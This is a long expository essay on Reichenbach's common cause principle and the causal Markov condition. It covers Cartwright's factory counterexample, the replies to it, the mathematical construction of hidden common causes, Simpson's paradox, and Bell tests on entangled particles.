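Chemistry helps explain why we don't find such factories. A large batch might contain 10²⁴ molecules. If each forms with probability 0.8, independently of the rest, the yield will be within a trillionth of 80% every time. The amounts of chemical and pollutant would still vary together within that margin, but no instrument could detect the correlation. For whole batches to fail, something has to act on all the molecules at once, such as a spoiled catalyst, and that is a common cause the example leaves out. The owner could make the failures truly random by using a Geiger counter to start the reaction, but then the counter's click would screen off the chemical from the pollutant.

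Glymour also gives evidence that the condition works in practice. From 45 samples of Spartina grass in the Cape Fear estuary, he and his collaborators inferred that acidity was the only one of 14 measured variables that directly influenced how much grass grew. The biologist who had collected the samples believed that salt mattered too. They then obtained the biologist's doctoral thesis, which described a greenhouse experiment with randomly assigned treatments. Acidity affected growth, but salt and aeration did not when acidity was held constant. This is a success, but Glymour chose it himself as one of five examples, and it tests the Markov condition only in combination with other assumptions such as faithfulness.

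*Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* describes another practical gain. A medical program built on logical rules gave correct advice in 39% of cases, and a replacement built on a Bayesian network did so in over 90%. Bayesian networks satisfy the Markov condition by definition.

One part of Glymour's defence is less convincing. In some physical systems, the present state does not screen off the past. In hysteresis, for example, a material's response depends on its history. Glymour says that in such cases we ordinarily conclude our description of the state is incomplete. This is usually sensible, but if we always drew that conclusion, we could never find a counterexample, and the condition would no longer be an empirical hypothesis.

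### The argument from manipulation

Daniel Hausman and James Woodward tried to give the causal Markov condition a firmer basis than experience. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), they argue that the condition is implicit in the view that people can use causes to manipulate their effects, and that nobody can reject the condition without giving up that view.

They argue roughly as follows. If X still varies when all its known causes are held fixed, some other influence must be acting on it, and this influence works like an experiment that changes X and nothing else. If Y changes when X does, X counts as a cause of Y by the usual test. So if neither X nor Y causes the other, they must be independent once the causes of X are fixed.

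The weak step is the assumption that any remaining variation in X comes from an influence on X alone. Once Cheap-but-Dirty's process is running, chance still determines whether it produces the chemical, and the same chance event determines whether it produces the pollutant. Cartwright denies the assumption about X, and in *Modularity* she also rejects the idea behind it, that one can always change how one effect is produced without changing the rest of the system.

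Hausman and Woodward's second reply concerned the factory itself. As Gebharter and Retzlaff report it, the active factory causes the process to "fire" with probability 0.8, and the firing makes both the chemical and the pollutant certain, so it would screen off one from the other. Cartwright answered in 2002 that her story contains no such event. Her answer can be challenged, since most real processes have many intermediate stages. But if "firing" is just another word for making the chemical and the pollutant, it isn't an earlier event and cannot be their cause.

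In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward later conceded gaps in their argument and reformulated it, but still doubted that the condition typically fails for by-products of chancy causes. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, from the same year, they argued that violations conflict with a widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously.

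Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replied that Hausman and Woodward's proof is invalid. She added that its premise is that any relation which passes a certain test is causal, which is not really a claim about using causes to manipulate effects. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* also finds the proof invalid and its conclusion weaker than the Markov condition. The appeal to spontaneous correlations is more candid than the proof, since it describes what most people expect of the world, but that expectation fails in the case of the factory.

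### Accepting the examples

Some philosophers accept the examples and change the theory. Gerhard Schurz proposed in 2017 to weaken the Markov condition so that an interactive cause need not screen off its effects when it is active. Gebharter and Retzlaff object that this leaves the remaining correlation unexplained. They keep the condition and add a dashed two-headed arrow to the graph to represent noncausal dependence. In the brick, this dependence comes from the conservation of mass, and in the factory, from chemical laws that allow the chemical to form only together with the pollutant. Pouring the chemical into its storage tank will not make the pollutant appear in the other tank, so neither causes the other.

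One of their illustrations doesn't need the new arrow. An uncle leaves money to his nephew and niece, and after his death a coin toss decides whether the will takes effect. The death does not screen off one inheritance from the other, but the coin toss, which is also a cause of both, does.

The dashed arrow describes the brick and the decaying particle well, but it behaves mathematically just like a hidden common cause, and Gebharter and Retzlaff acknowledge that telling the two apart is an unsolved problem. If the links it represents exist, a correlation between events that do not cause each other may be evidence of a common cause or of a law that connects them. The Markov condition still holds as a rule about graphs, but Reichenbach's inference from correlation to causation becomes weaker.

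### Events that overlap

Another defence of the principle is that the two effects are not distinct events. Suppose a chancy process throws a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. Region A covers a tenth of the board and lies inside region B, which covers a fifth. Every dart that hits A also hits B, so the probability of hitting both is 0.1, while the product of the separate probabilities is 0.02. The throw causes both hits but does not screen them off from each other, and if the throw is truly chancy, nothing else does. Yet the correlation needs no causal explanation, because hitting A is one way of hitting B.

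The philosopher David Lewis met this problem in his theory of causation, which analyzes causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who had not typed the letters L-e-w would not have typed "Lewis", but typing those letters was part of typing the name, not a cause of it. Lewis therefore allowed causal relations only between distinct events, which excludes pairs in which one event logically entails the other or the two overlap in space and time. The common cause principle seems to need the same restriction.

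Distinctness is hard to define when A and B overlap almost completely but neither contains the other. Intuitively, such events are not distinct. But if overlap disqualifies a pair, it disqualifies every correlated pair, because we can draw the probabilities of any two events as areas on a board, and the areas of correlated events overlap. In the theatre troupe, the leading man and leading lady are each ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%. Their illnesses are the principle's standard example, so a definition of distinctness that excluded them would be useless.

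Arntzenius shows that the way quantities are defined doesn't settle whether they are separate, either. Let X and Y be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and let D = X + Y and E = X − Y. Then E is 0 half the time, but it is always 0 when D is 2, so D and E are correlated. If we deny that D and E are separate quantities because both come from X and Y, someone who starts with D and E can say the same about X and Y, since X = (D + E)/2 and Y = (D − E)/2. Any reason to prefer one pair must come from outside the algebra, for instance that X and Y belong to objects in different places.

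That reason doesn't rule out the brick as a counterexample, because its pieces also end up in different places. The two masses are distinct by Lewis's criterion, since a law of nature, not a rule of logic, prevents one piece from weighing 1.2 kg and the other 1 kg. One could reply that where the crack ran settles both masses, much as a single dart settles whether it hit A and whether it hit B. A stricter criterion, which counts two events as one whenever the same chance outcome settles both, would rule out the brick, the factory and Compton scattering as counterexamples. But it would also make the principle true by definition in every case where a chancy cause might refute it.

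### Conceptual truth, empirical claim and large-scale chance

Whether Cartwright's factory refutes the principle depends on what kind of claim the principle is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if the principle is a conceptual truth about causes and probabilities, a coherent story is enough to refute it, and Glymour's question about where the factory is doesn't matter. If it is an empirical generalisation, he is entitled to ask for a real factory. Cartwright wins the argument over the conceptual claim, since nobody has shown that her factory is inconceivable, and Hausman and Woodward's attempt relies on the assumption she rejects. Glymour has the stronger case on the empirical claim for objects of everyday size.

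Chance does affect everyday objects. In an example of Arntzenius's, Cleopatra offers a hundred slaves a goblet of wine each. Every goblet contains one molecule of poison, which is enough to kill, and each slave drinks half of the wine. The poison reddens both hands before death, so each hand reddens with probability 1/2, and so do both together. Nothing visible beforehand distinguishes the slaves who will live from those who will die, so no large-scale event screens off one hand from the other, but the molecule's position when the slave drinks does.

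The example refutes only a version of the principle restricted to events people can see. This would be true even if the molecule's position were purely random, because the molecule would still be in one half of the wine or the other before either hand reddened. A counterexample must involve a chance outcome that produces both effects directly, with no event in between that a defender could name as the common cause. Large-scale effects of small-scale chance normally develop over time and pass through such an event first.

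This fits Arntzenius's explanation of why the principle usually works. When one process splits into two that stay apart in space, the small disturbances acting on each are normally independent from then on. He therefore recommends describing the cause at the moment of the split, not well before it. For the actors, that is the food as it goes onto their two plates, and for the brick, the finished crack. Van Fraassen's decaying particle is the exception, because nothing before the split fixes the two momenta. If each part later sets off a detector, the directions in which the parts left cannot always serve as the common cause of the two clicks, because in quantum theory the parts cannot always be assigned definite directions before the detectors respond.

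## Two correlated events and the hidden common cause that always fits

Defenders of the common cause principle often answer a counterexample such as Cartwright's factory by suggesting that some unnoticed earlier event screens off the effects from each other. They can always find a candidate, because for any two correlated events it is possible to construct a hidden event that meets all four of Reichenbach's conditions, and usually infinitely many such events.

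### Three causes for one correlation

Suppose that in every 1,000 trials, events A and B happen together 400 times, each happens alone 100 times, and neither happens 400 times. If these shares are the true probabilities, with no sampling error, then A and B each have probability 0.5 and happen together with probability 0.4. If they were independent, they would happen together with probability 0.25.

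Let C be an event with probability 0.375. When C happens, A and B are both certain. When it does not, each has probability 0.2, independently of the other. Then A has probability 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5, and so does B. Both happen with probability 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.04 = 0.4. C therefore reproduces the figures exactly and meets the four conditions. Other events would fit too. One has probability 0.5 and gives A and B a probability of about 0.887 each when it happens and about 0.113 each when it does not. Another is an event without which A and B are impossible.

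| | Probability of C | A, or B, if C happens | A, or B, if C does not | C, if only one of A and B happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.375 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second cause | 0.5 | 0.887 | 0.113 | 0.5 |
| Third cause | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

More trials would not help to choose among these causes, because all three give the same probabilities for A and B. Observing C would help, as the last column shows. In trials where only one of the two events happened, C would always be absent if the first cause is right and always present if the third is.

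In 1999 Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó, in *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause*, worked out the full range of possibilities. Write t for the probability of A given C and s for the probability of B given C. Here each can take any value from 0.8 to 1, and the choice fixes everything else. In particular,

p(C) = g / [(t − p(A)) × (s − p(B)) + g]

where g is the gap p(A & B) − p(A) × p(B), here 0.15. With t and s both equal to 1, this gives 0.15/0.4 = 0.375, the first cause. With t = 1 and s = 0.8, the numbers are those of A itself, since A trivially screens itself off from B. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues therefore count only causes that differ from both effects.

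The range narrows as the correlation gets stronger. In Cartwright's factory, the chemical and the pollutant always appear together on the days the process runs, so t and s must both equal 1. The only cause that fits is an event that happens on exactly the productive days, the "firing" that Hausman and Woodward proposed and Cartwright rejected.

### Why a larger space always contains a cause

A probability space is a collection of events with a probability for each. It may contain a correlation but no common cause of it because it includes too few events. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues proved that any classical probability space with a finite set of correlations can be extended to a larger one that contains a common cause for each correlation and keeps the probabilities of the original events.

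The proof puts a hidden mark on some of the trials. The first cause is a mark on 375 of the 400 trials in which both events happened, and on no others. A and B both happened in every marked trial, so they are independent among those trials. Of the 625 unmarked trials, A happened in 125, B in 125 and both in 25, which are shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.04. Since 0.04 is 0.2 × 0.2, A and B are independent among the unmarked trials too. The second cause is a mark on 98.4% of the trials with both events, half of those with only one, and 1.6% of those with neither.

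In the formal proof, every possible outcome has a marked and an unmarked copy, and the two copies share its original probability. Adding a second mark in the same way explains a second correlation and leaves the first mark and all earlier probabilities unchanged.

The proof decides which trials to mark by looking at A and B. Someone could do the same in real life by watching both events and then ringing a bell in 375 of every 400 trials in which both happened. The bell would meet all four conditions, although it rings too late to cause A or B. *Distinguishing Causality Principles* (2012) calls Reichenbach's definition incomplete because it does not require that C be able to affect A and B, and calls this omission the deepest problem with the principle.

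The theorem also lets each correlation have a different cause. As *Causation, Measurement Relevance and No-conspiracy in EPR* (2009) points out, a single cause for several correlations need not exist, even formally. Suppose A and B always happen together, with probability 1/2, and D and E always happen together, with probability 1/3. A yes-or-no cause of the first pair must have probability 1/2 and a yes-or-no cause of the second must have probability 1/3, so no single event can be the cause of both pairs, though a cause with more than two values could be.

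### Spaces that already contain their causes

Some probability spaces already contain a common cause for every correlation, so they need no enlarging. Zalán Gyenis and Miklós Rédei proved in 2011 that a classical space with at least one correlation has this property if and only if it has at most one atom. An atom is an event with positive probability that cannot be divided into less probable parts, such as rolling a six when the space records only the number thrown. In *Characterizing common cause closedness of quantum probability theories* (2015), Kitajima and Rédei proved the same result for quantum probability spaces.

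Atoms matter because a common cause often has to be part of another event. Burešová (2025), in *A Countable Boolean Algebra That Is Reichenbach's Common Cause Complete*, states that any part of the event "A and B" is a common cause if its probability equals the gap g divided by the probability that neither event happens. In the example this is 0.15/0.4 = 0.375, which gives the first cause again. A space that records only whether A and B happened has four atoms, and "both happened" is one of them, so it has no part with probability 0.375. If the space describes a point picked at random on a line, every event has parts of every smaller probability. Burešová shows that a much smaller space is enough, containing only finite unions of intervals with rational endpoints.

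Every classical probability space can be embedded in one without atoms, so a single enlargement can provide common causes for all its correlations at once. The cause can also have more than two values. Mazzola and Evans (2017), in *Do Reichenbachian Common Cause Systems of Arbitrary Finite Size Exist?*, repaired a faulty 2006 proof that any finite number of mutually exclusive causes can together explain a given correlation. An investigator who knows only how often A and B happen, separately and together, therefore cannot tell whether the hidden cause has two values or twenty.

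### What could count against the principle

If anything that meets the four conditions counts as a common cause, these results mean that no data can refute the principle. A correlation with no common cause in the current description shows only that the description is incomplete. Kitajima and Rédei connect this to Karl Popper's point that no observation can refute a claim that something exists somewhere, because nobody can search the whole universe. They suggest asking instead whether well-confirmed scientific theories contain the causes that the principle requires.

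The theorem doesn't prove the principle either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it supports the principle only if the enlarged space belongs to a theory that has passed empirical tests.

A supposed common cause can be tested once it has to meet further demands. Fisher, for example, said that a hidden gene caused both smoking and lung cancer. By the theorem, some hidden yes-or-no event fits any table of smokers and cancer cases, so the table alone could never have refuted him. But identical twins share their genes, and when only one of a pair had smoked, that twin was much more likely to develop lung cancer. This is strong evidence against a genetic common cause, but not against an unspecified one.

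Other requirements specify when and where the cause must occur, or what it must be independent of. If the cause must be a fault in a particular fuse box before nine o'clock, someone can inspect the box. The arguments against common causes of the correlations between entangled particles also rely on such requirements.

### Whether such causes are only formal devices

San Pedro accepts the criticism that the enlarged spaces are "merely a formal device" and that many of the causes in them will have no physical meaning, like the lateness of the year in Sober's table. He replies that a space can be enlarged in many ways, so one of the enlarged spaces may well contain an event that makes sense as a cause. He admits that the theorem supports the principle only for someone who already accepts both that common causes exist and that the four conditions describe them.

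The number of candidates is a weaker defence than it looks. A real common cause, if there is one, will not be ruled out for having the wrong probabilities, but for the same reason, fitting the data is no evidence for any particular candidate. The mathematics gives only sets of probabilities and doesn't show that any event in the world has them.

San Pedro also treats the lack of a physically sensible candidate as a sign that a correlation is purely formal. This works for sea levels and bread prices because we know a good deal about both, but it would be risky where we know less. A theatre company that knew nothing about bacteria, and whose food looked and smelled fresh, would have found no sensible cause for its actors' illnesses. The theorem gives us a reason to keep looking for a cause, which is close to how San Pedro uses it, but no way to know when to stop.

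### The most likely common cause

If many causes fit, choosing one takes either prior knowledge or a rule, as Hovhannisyan, Weigert and Allahverdyan (2026) observe in *Common causes for quantum identical particles*. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2023) had already proposed a rule in *The most likely common cause*, assuming that a common cause exists and that the number of its values is known. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, but all the candidates make the data equally probable. The paper therefore uses a slightly altered likelihood, which in effect selects the cause with the highest entropy, the one that leaves the most uncertainty about whether C happened once A and B are known.

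In the example, this uncertainty is 0.13 bits for the first and third causes and 0.29 bits for the second, which is the maximum, so the rule selects the second cause. If A and B are independent, the rule selects a C that has no influence on either of them, as it should.

Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan apply the rule to Reichenbach's two geysers. They suppose that both spout with probability 0.1, each spouts alone with probability 0.01, and neither spouts with probability 0.88. The rule gives a common cause that occurs with probability 0.113. Each geyser spouts with probability 0.941 when the cause is present and 0.004 when it is absent. They conclude that rare events that usually happen together most likely have a rare cause that nearly guarantees them.

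An older method minimises the entropy of C itself, and here it would select the first or the third cause, which tie. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan object that such causes mix certainty with chance in a way that needs special justification, and that they can predict no better than the effects do. Under the first cause, learning that C did not happen lowers the probability of A to 0.2, as does learning that B did not happen. The second cause predicts A better than B does, whether or not it happens, because it puts the probability of A at 0.887 or 0.113, while B puts it at 0.8 or 0.2.

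This is a reasonable argument about what a cause should do for a forecaster, but it doesn't show that real causes are like this. We can test the rule on the theatre troupe, where we know the cause. The tainted food had probability 0.1 and raised each actor's probability of illness from 0.1 to 0.8. Given only how often the actors fell ill, separately and together, the rule selects an event with probability of about 0.34 that raises each actor's probability of illness from about 0.02 to 0.46. A stage manager who trusted the rule would look for something that goes wrong about one night in three, although the food was bad one night in ten.

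### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, an association reverses when the data are split into groups. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan take the following death rates from an earlier comparison of people who tested positive for COVID-19 in China and Italy.

| | China | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 to 79 | 5.07% | 4.90% |
| Aged 80 and over | 15.0% | 13.5% |
| Both groups together | 6.08% | 7.60% |

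China had the higher death rate in each age group, but Italy had the higher rate overall because 31% of the Italian cases were aged 80 or over, compared with 10% of the Chinese cases. Such reversals are uncommon but not extremely rare. About 4% of the tables that Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan generated at random showed one, and a different way of generating tables had given under 2%.

The usual advice is to use the causal graph to choose between the figures within groups and the overall figures. If the grouping variable influences both the treatment and the outcome, it is a confounder, and the figures within groups are the right ones. For instance, if a patient's sex affects both whether she gets a drug and whether she recovers, the right comparison is women with women. If the treatment influences the grouping variable, the overall figures are right. If a plant variety yields more because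 it grows taller, the comparison should count that extra yield.

Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle*, consider cases where neither graph applies. They suppose that a hidden common cause C links the grouping variable to the treatment and the outcome, and screens off the grouping variable from the other two jointly. The right comparison then holds C fixed. They prove that if all four variables have just two values, holding any such C fixed gives the same direction of association between treatment and outcome as holding the grouping variable fixed. The figures within groups therefore show the correct direction even if nobody has observed C.

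Their version for quantities that follow a bell curve shows why. Let k be the part of the covariance between treatment and outcome that comes from C, and let d be the rest. Then:

- With nothing held fixed, the covariance is d + k.
- With the grouping variable held fixed, it is d + εk, where ε lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller the more closely the grouping variable tracks C.
- With C held fixed, it is d.

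If d is −1, k is 3 and ε is 0.2, the covariance is 2 overall, −0.4 with the grouping variable held fixed, and −1 with C held fixed. Holding the grouping variable fixed removes part of C's influence. If that reverses the sign, removing the rest moves the covariance further in the same direction.

The result depends on C having only two values. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan report that when C has three, some causes agree with the groups, some agree with the overall figures, and some give different directions for different values of C. Since we cannot tell from the data how many values a hidden cause has, the theorem applies only where there is some other reason to believe it has two.

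Their applications are less convincing than the theorem. For COVID-19, they propose the quality of the healthcare system as the common cause of the population's age and its death rate, and conclude that China did worse than Italy. The earlier analysis, which treated age as a step between country and death, concluded the opposite. But their condition requires that age make no difference to the risk of death among people in the same country with the same quality of healthcare. In both countries, people aged 80 and over died at almost three times the rate of the younger group, and it is hard to believe that a difference between just two levels of healthcare quality explains this.

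The same problem affects their other main example, a survey in which women who smoked were less likely to die over twenty years than non-smokers, although smokers died more often in each age group. They suggest that genes are a common cause of smoking and age. If so, two women with the same genes, one aged 30 and the other 70, would have to be equally likely to die in the next twenty years. The figures within age groups are surely right, but the ordinary reason for using them is better, which is that age affects the risk of death and older and younger women had different smoking habits.

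### Three events that are independent in pairs

Reichenbach's principle concerns pairs of events, but three events can be dependent even when every pair of them is independent. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and let A be heads on the first, B heads on the second, and D that the coins match. Each event has probability 1/2 and each pair happens together with probability 1/4, so every pair is independent. But all three happen whenever both coins land heads, which has probability 1/4. If the three were independent, that probability would be 1/8. The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink discussed this in 1999 as Bernstein's paradox.

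The coin example needs no further explanation, because the two coins determine whether they match. But if three distant laboratories reported simultaneous events with these probabilities, any two of the results would determine the third, yet a principle that starts from correlated pairs would not apply. Such cases are not rare. If three events each have probability 1/2 and are independent in pairs, the probability that all three happen can be anything from 0 to 1/4, and they are fully independent only when it is exactly 1/8.

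*Comparing causality principles* avoids the paradox by also applying the principle to combinations of events. The event "B and D" has probability 1/4. The probability that it occurs together with A is also 1/4, but would be 1/8 if the two were independent. A is therefore correlated with "B and D", and the principle does require a cause.

But combinations do not solve every problem with three or more events. Suppose three lamps always go out together. Reichenbach's principle requires only a common cause for each pair, so three separate fuses, each shared by two of the lamps, could satisfy it. In *A missing causal principle*, Centeno, Coquet and colleagues (2026) propose a coordination principle that would rule this out. It requires any number of perfectly coordinated variables to share a single common cause. They define variables as perfectly coordinated when they all agree on the same random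 result and all results are equally likely.

The three-lamp case has a short proof for ordinary causes. Suppose the three fuses are independent, with x shared by lamps 1 and 2, y by lamps 1 and 3, and z by lamps 2 and 3. Lamp 1 always matches lamp 2, which y cannot affect, so the state of lamp 1 cannot depend on y. Lamp 1 also always matches lamp 3, which x cannot affect, so its state cannot depend on x either. Lamp 1 therefore never changes, so if the lamps do go out together at random, something must affect all three.

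Centeno and colleagues credit earlier work with the general proof for classical theories, and prove that the principle also holds in quantum theory. The principle does not follow from the two causal principles that physicists usually assume: no influence travels faster than light, and variables without a common cause are independent. To show this, they construct an imaginary theory that obeys both, in which four parties coordinate perfectly although no cause reaches all four.

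Real lamps and instruments are never perfectly coordinated. If lamps 1 and 2 copy one coin and lamp 3 copies another, all three agree half the time without a cause common to all of them, compared with a quarter of the time if each copies its own coin. Centeno and colleagues derive limits on such agreement in quantum theory, so under that theory a high enough rate of agreement is evidence of a common cause. They leave open how much agreement any reasonable theory should allow without one.

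## Entangled particles: correlations that no ordinary common cause explains

We can always construct a hidden common cause for a single correlation. Entangled particles are harder to explain this way because they produce several correlations, and an ordinary common cause has to account for all of them at once. Two particles are entangled if quantum theory describes the pair completely but gives neither particle a complete description of its own.

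In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen used pairs of entangled particles to argue that quantum theory leaves something out. In a later version by the physicist David Bohm, a source sends the two particles to distant places, and whenever experimenters make the same measurement on both, the results match. Price and Wharton (2025) point out in *Taming Entanglement* that Einstein and his colleagues were in effect using the common cause principle. They thought a direct influence between distant particles was absurd, so they concluded that the particles had to carry something from the source that fixed the results.

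In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that under plausible assumptions no common cause can produce all the correlations that quantum theory predicts. Reichenbach had come close to the problem. Cavalcanti and Lal (2018), in *On modifications of Reichenbach's principle of common cause*, recall his 1944 proof that any fuller description of a quantum system than the standard one would involve "causal anomalies". But he considered single systems, and does not seem to have realised that separated pairs of particles would threaten his principle.

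### A Bell test

A source emits pairs of entangled particles and sends the two particles in each pair to separate, distant stations. Each station has a device with a switch. In every run, a random process sets each switch to 0 or 1, and each device then shows +1 or −1. The stations are so far apart, and the devices so fast, that light leaving one station when its switch is set would reach the other only after the device there had shown its result. Experimenters later combine the two stations' records.

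They sort the runs by the four combinations of settings and multiply the two results in each run. The product is +1 if the results agree and −1 if they differ. Write E(0,1) for the average product when the first switch is at 0 and the second at 1, and likewise for the other combinations. The quantity of interest is

S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1)

S is large if the results usually agree in the first three combinations and usually differ when both switches are at 1. A run counts as a success if its results fit this pattern. If the four combinations are equally common, the success rate is 1/2 + S/8.

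Suppose each pair leaves the source with a plan that fixes the result for either setting at either station. A plan that always gives +1 succeeds in three of the four combinations of settings, and no plan succeeds in all four. If the results agree in the first three combinations, all four planned results are the same, so they also agree in the last, where they must differ to succeed. The best possible success rate for a plan is therefore 3/4, which corresponds to S = 2.

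### Why a common cause cannot take S above 2

The same limit holds if the common cause only makes results more or less likely. Let λ stand for the common cause, which can have any number of values and include anything in the shared past of the two stations. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Screening off: given λ and the settings, the two results are independent.
- Locality: given λ, the probabilities at one station do not depend on the setting at the other.
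- Setting independence: λ has the same probabilities whatever the settings are.

For a given λ, let a₀ and a₁ be the average results at the first station with its switch at 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ the same at the second. All four lie between −1 and 1. By screening off, the average product is the product of the averages. By locality, the first station's average is a₀ whenever its switch is at 0, whatever the other switch does. For a given λ, the combination is therefore

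a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ − a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁)

Since a₀ and a₁ lie between −1 and 1, the right side cannot exceed |b₀ + b₁| + |b₀ − b₁|. That sum is twice the larger of |b₀| and |b₁|, so it is at most 2.

Because of setting independence, each of the four measured averages is an average over λ with the same weights. S is then an average of numbers that never exceed 2, so S ≤ 2. This is the CHSH inequality, which John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969. Without setting independence, the weights could differ and this last step would fail.

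Quantum theory predicts a higher value. A setting is the direction along which a station measures its particle, and for one standard entangled state the average product of the two results is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the first station measures at 0° or 90° and the second at 45° or −45°, the directions are 45° apart in three combinations, which gives an average of 0.707, and 135° apart in the fourth, which gives −0.707. S is then 4 × 0.707, or about 2.83, and the success rate is about 85%, the highest values that quantum theory allows. Each station still records +1 half the time, whatever the other station does, so nobody can use the correlation to send a message.

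### What the experiments found

Experiments from the 1970s onwards found values above 2, but they left loopholes. In some experiments, the stations were too close together or too slow to rule out a signal between them. In others, the detectors missed many particles, so the recorded pairs could have been a biased sample, like the returning bombers.

*Bell tests for nonclassicality in collider processes* (2026) describes how this bias works in data from particle accelerators. Each pair carries two hidden directions, and the analysis keeps a run only if those directions fall within regions that depend on the settings. The hidden directions in the kept runs therefore vary with the settings. Setting independence fails among these runs, even though it holds across the full set, so the kept runs can give a value above 2.

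In 2015 Bas Hensen, Ronald Hanson and colleagues at Delft closed both loopholes in a single experiment. They used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart, a distance light covers in about 4.3 microseconds. Each electron emitted a photon, and a detector between the diamonds signalled when the two photons had met in a way that entangled the electrons. The experimenters counted every run that the detector signalled, whatever the electrons then did. The success rate over 245 runs was about 80%. Under the three assumptions, the probability of doing so well by chance was at most 0.039. That is modest evidence on its own, but groups in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, closed the same loopholes with photons later that year and obtained far smaller probabilities.

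| Experiment | Distance | Runs | S | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft, 2015 | 1.3 km | 245 | 2.42 | 0.20 |
| Munich, 2017 | 398 m | 10,000 | 2.221 | 0.033 |
| Zurich, 2023 | 30 m | over 1 million | 2.0747 | 0.0033 |

The Zurich group used superconducting circuits, and its value is the closest to the limit of 2 because entanglement between such circuits is hard to preserve. The value is still more than 22 standard errors above that limit. Work on narrower loopholes continues. *Test of the essential collapse-locality loophole* (2026) concerns the possibility that a result becomes definite only some time after a detector responds, which might give a signal time to pass.

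### One cause for all the correlations, or one for each

In 1982, Bas van Fraassen applied Bell's theorem to Reichenbach's principle. He started from the perfect matching that Einstein and his colleagues had used. If the two results always match when both stations measure in the same direction, and a common cause screens them off from each other, the cause must fix both results. Otherwise they would sometimes differ by chance, as the two pieces of the brick would if their masses were independent.

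Each station can now choose among three directions, at 0°, 60° and 120°. If a pair's fixed results for 0° and 120° differ, its result for 60° must differ from one of them. The results for 0° and 120° can therefore differ no more often than those for 0° and 60° and those for 60° and 120° combined. Quantum theory predicts differences in 25% of runs for directions 60° apart and in 75% for directions 120° apart, which is more than the 50% that fixed results would allow. Van Fraassen concluded that some correlations have no common cause and that science does not need one for them.

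The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that he assumed one common cause for all the correlations, although Reichenbach's principle lets each have its own. Suppose that C₁ is the common cause of the matching results at 0°, C₂ at 60° and C₃ at 120°. Since these results always match, both are +1 if their cause happens and −1 if it does not. By locality, a station that measures at 0° gets +1 exactly when C₁ happens, whatever the other station measures. When one station measures at 0° and the other at 120°, their results therefore differ exactly when only one of C₁ and C₃ happens. If the frequency of each combination of causes does not depend on the settings, the three percentages conflict as before.

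Separate causes are therefore possible only if we weaken the other assumptions. The entry distinguishes a weak and a strong version of setting independence, which it calls "no-conspiracy". The weak version requires each cause to be independent of the settings for its own correlation. The strong version requires every combination of causes to be independent of every combination of settings. The entry also distinguishes locality among the observed results, which experimenters can check, from locality given the hidden causes, which they cannot. Separate causes can satisfy the weak version together with observed locality, but not the strong version together with hidden locality.

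The surviving explanations still link the hidden causes to the experimenters' choices, though less obviously. In the example, if hidden locality holds, C₁ and C₃ could each be unrelated to the settings even though the event "C₁ without C₃" was more common on runs where the experimenters happened to compare 0° with 120°.

### Influence between the stations, or on the settings

Defenders of Reichenbach can keep his principle unchanged if they drop locality or setting independence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin drops locality. Price lists him among those who hold that Bell tests involve direct causal connections despite relativity. If they do, one result helps cause the other, and the correlation fits the principle. Bohmian mechanics is a worked-out theory of this kind, in which a particle's motion can depend instantly on distant particles.

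According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two such distant results came first, so it is unclear which is the cause. People who believe in the influence usually answer that one point of view is correct, although no experiment can identify it. Beck (2026), in *Bell's theorem*, compares this answer to bringing back the ether, the undetectable medium that physicists once thought carried light.

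The second possibility, superdeterminism, is that an earlier cause influences both the particles and the settings. A small influence is enough. Suppose each pair carries a plan that fails for one of the four combinations of settings. If the settings are independent of the plan, the failing combination comes up in 25% of runs. To match quantum theory's success rate, it has to come up in about 15%.

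But the common cause would have to influence the settings however the experimenters chose them. In 2018 a group based its choices on light from distant quasars, so an earlier common cause would have had to act at least 7.8 billion years ago. If that were possible, random choices in any experiment might be biased in the same way. The data do not rule this out, but explaining Bell tests this way would mean giving up our means of learning from experiments.

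Retrocausal theories also deny setting independence but leave the experimenters' choices free. As Price explains, the settings influence the particles' state at the source, backwards in time. In the causal graph, arrows run from both settings to λ, and λ still screens off the results from each other. Locality holds too, since each result depends only on λ and the setting at its own station. The usual objection is that influencing the past could lead to paradox, for example if someone could observe λ and then choose settings that contradict it. A retrocausal theory therefore has to explain why nobody can do this.

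### Keeping the common cause and changing screening off

In Cavalcanti and Lal's version of Bell's theorem, which takes setting independence as a background assumption, the principle's two claims (causal explanation and screening off), relativity's limit on causes and the law of total probability cannot all be true. Under that law, the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities given each possible value of the cause, weighted by how likely each value is.

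If screening off is the false assumption, the entangled pair can still be the common cause of both results. John-Mark Allen and colleagues developed this idea in *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models*. They replace probabilities given the cause with an operator that describes how two outgoing quantum systems depend on an incoming one. If the incoming system is a complete common cause, the operator is a product with one factor for each outgoing system. They derive this condition from the assumption that quantum systems fundamentally evolve reversibly, much as Pearl and Verma derived the causal Markov condition from deterministic laws. The condition holds in a Bell test because one half of the pair goes to each station, but it does not imply the bound of 2.

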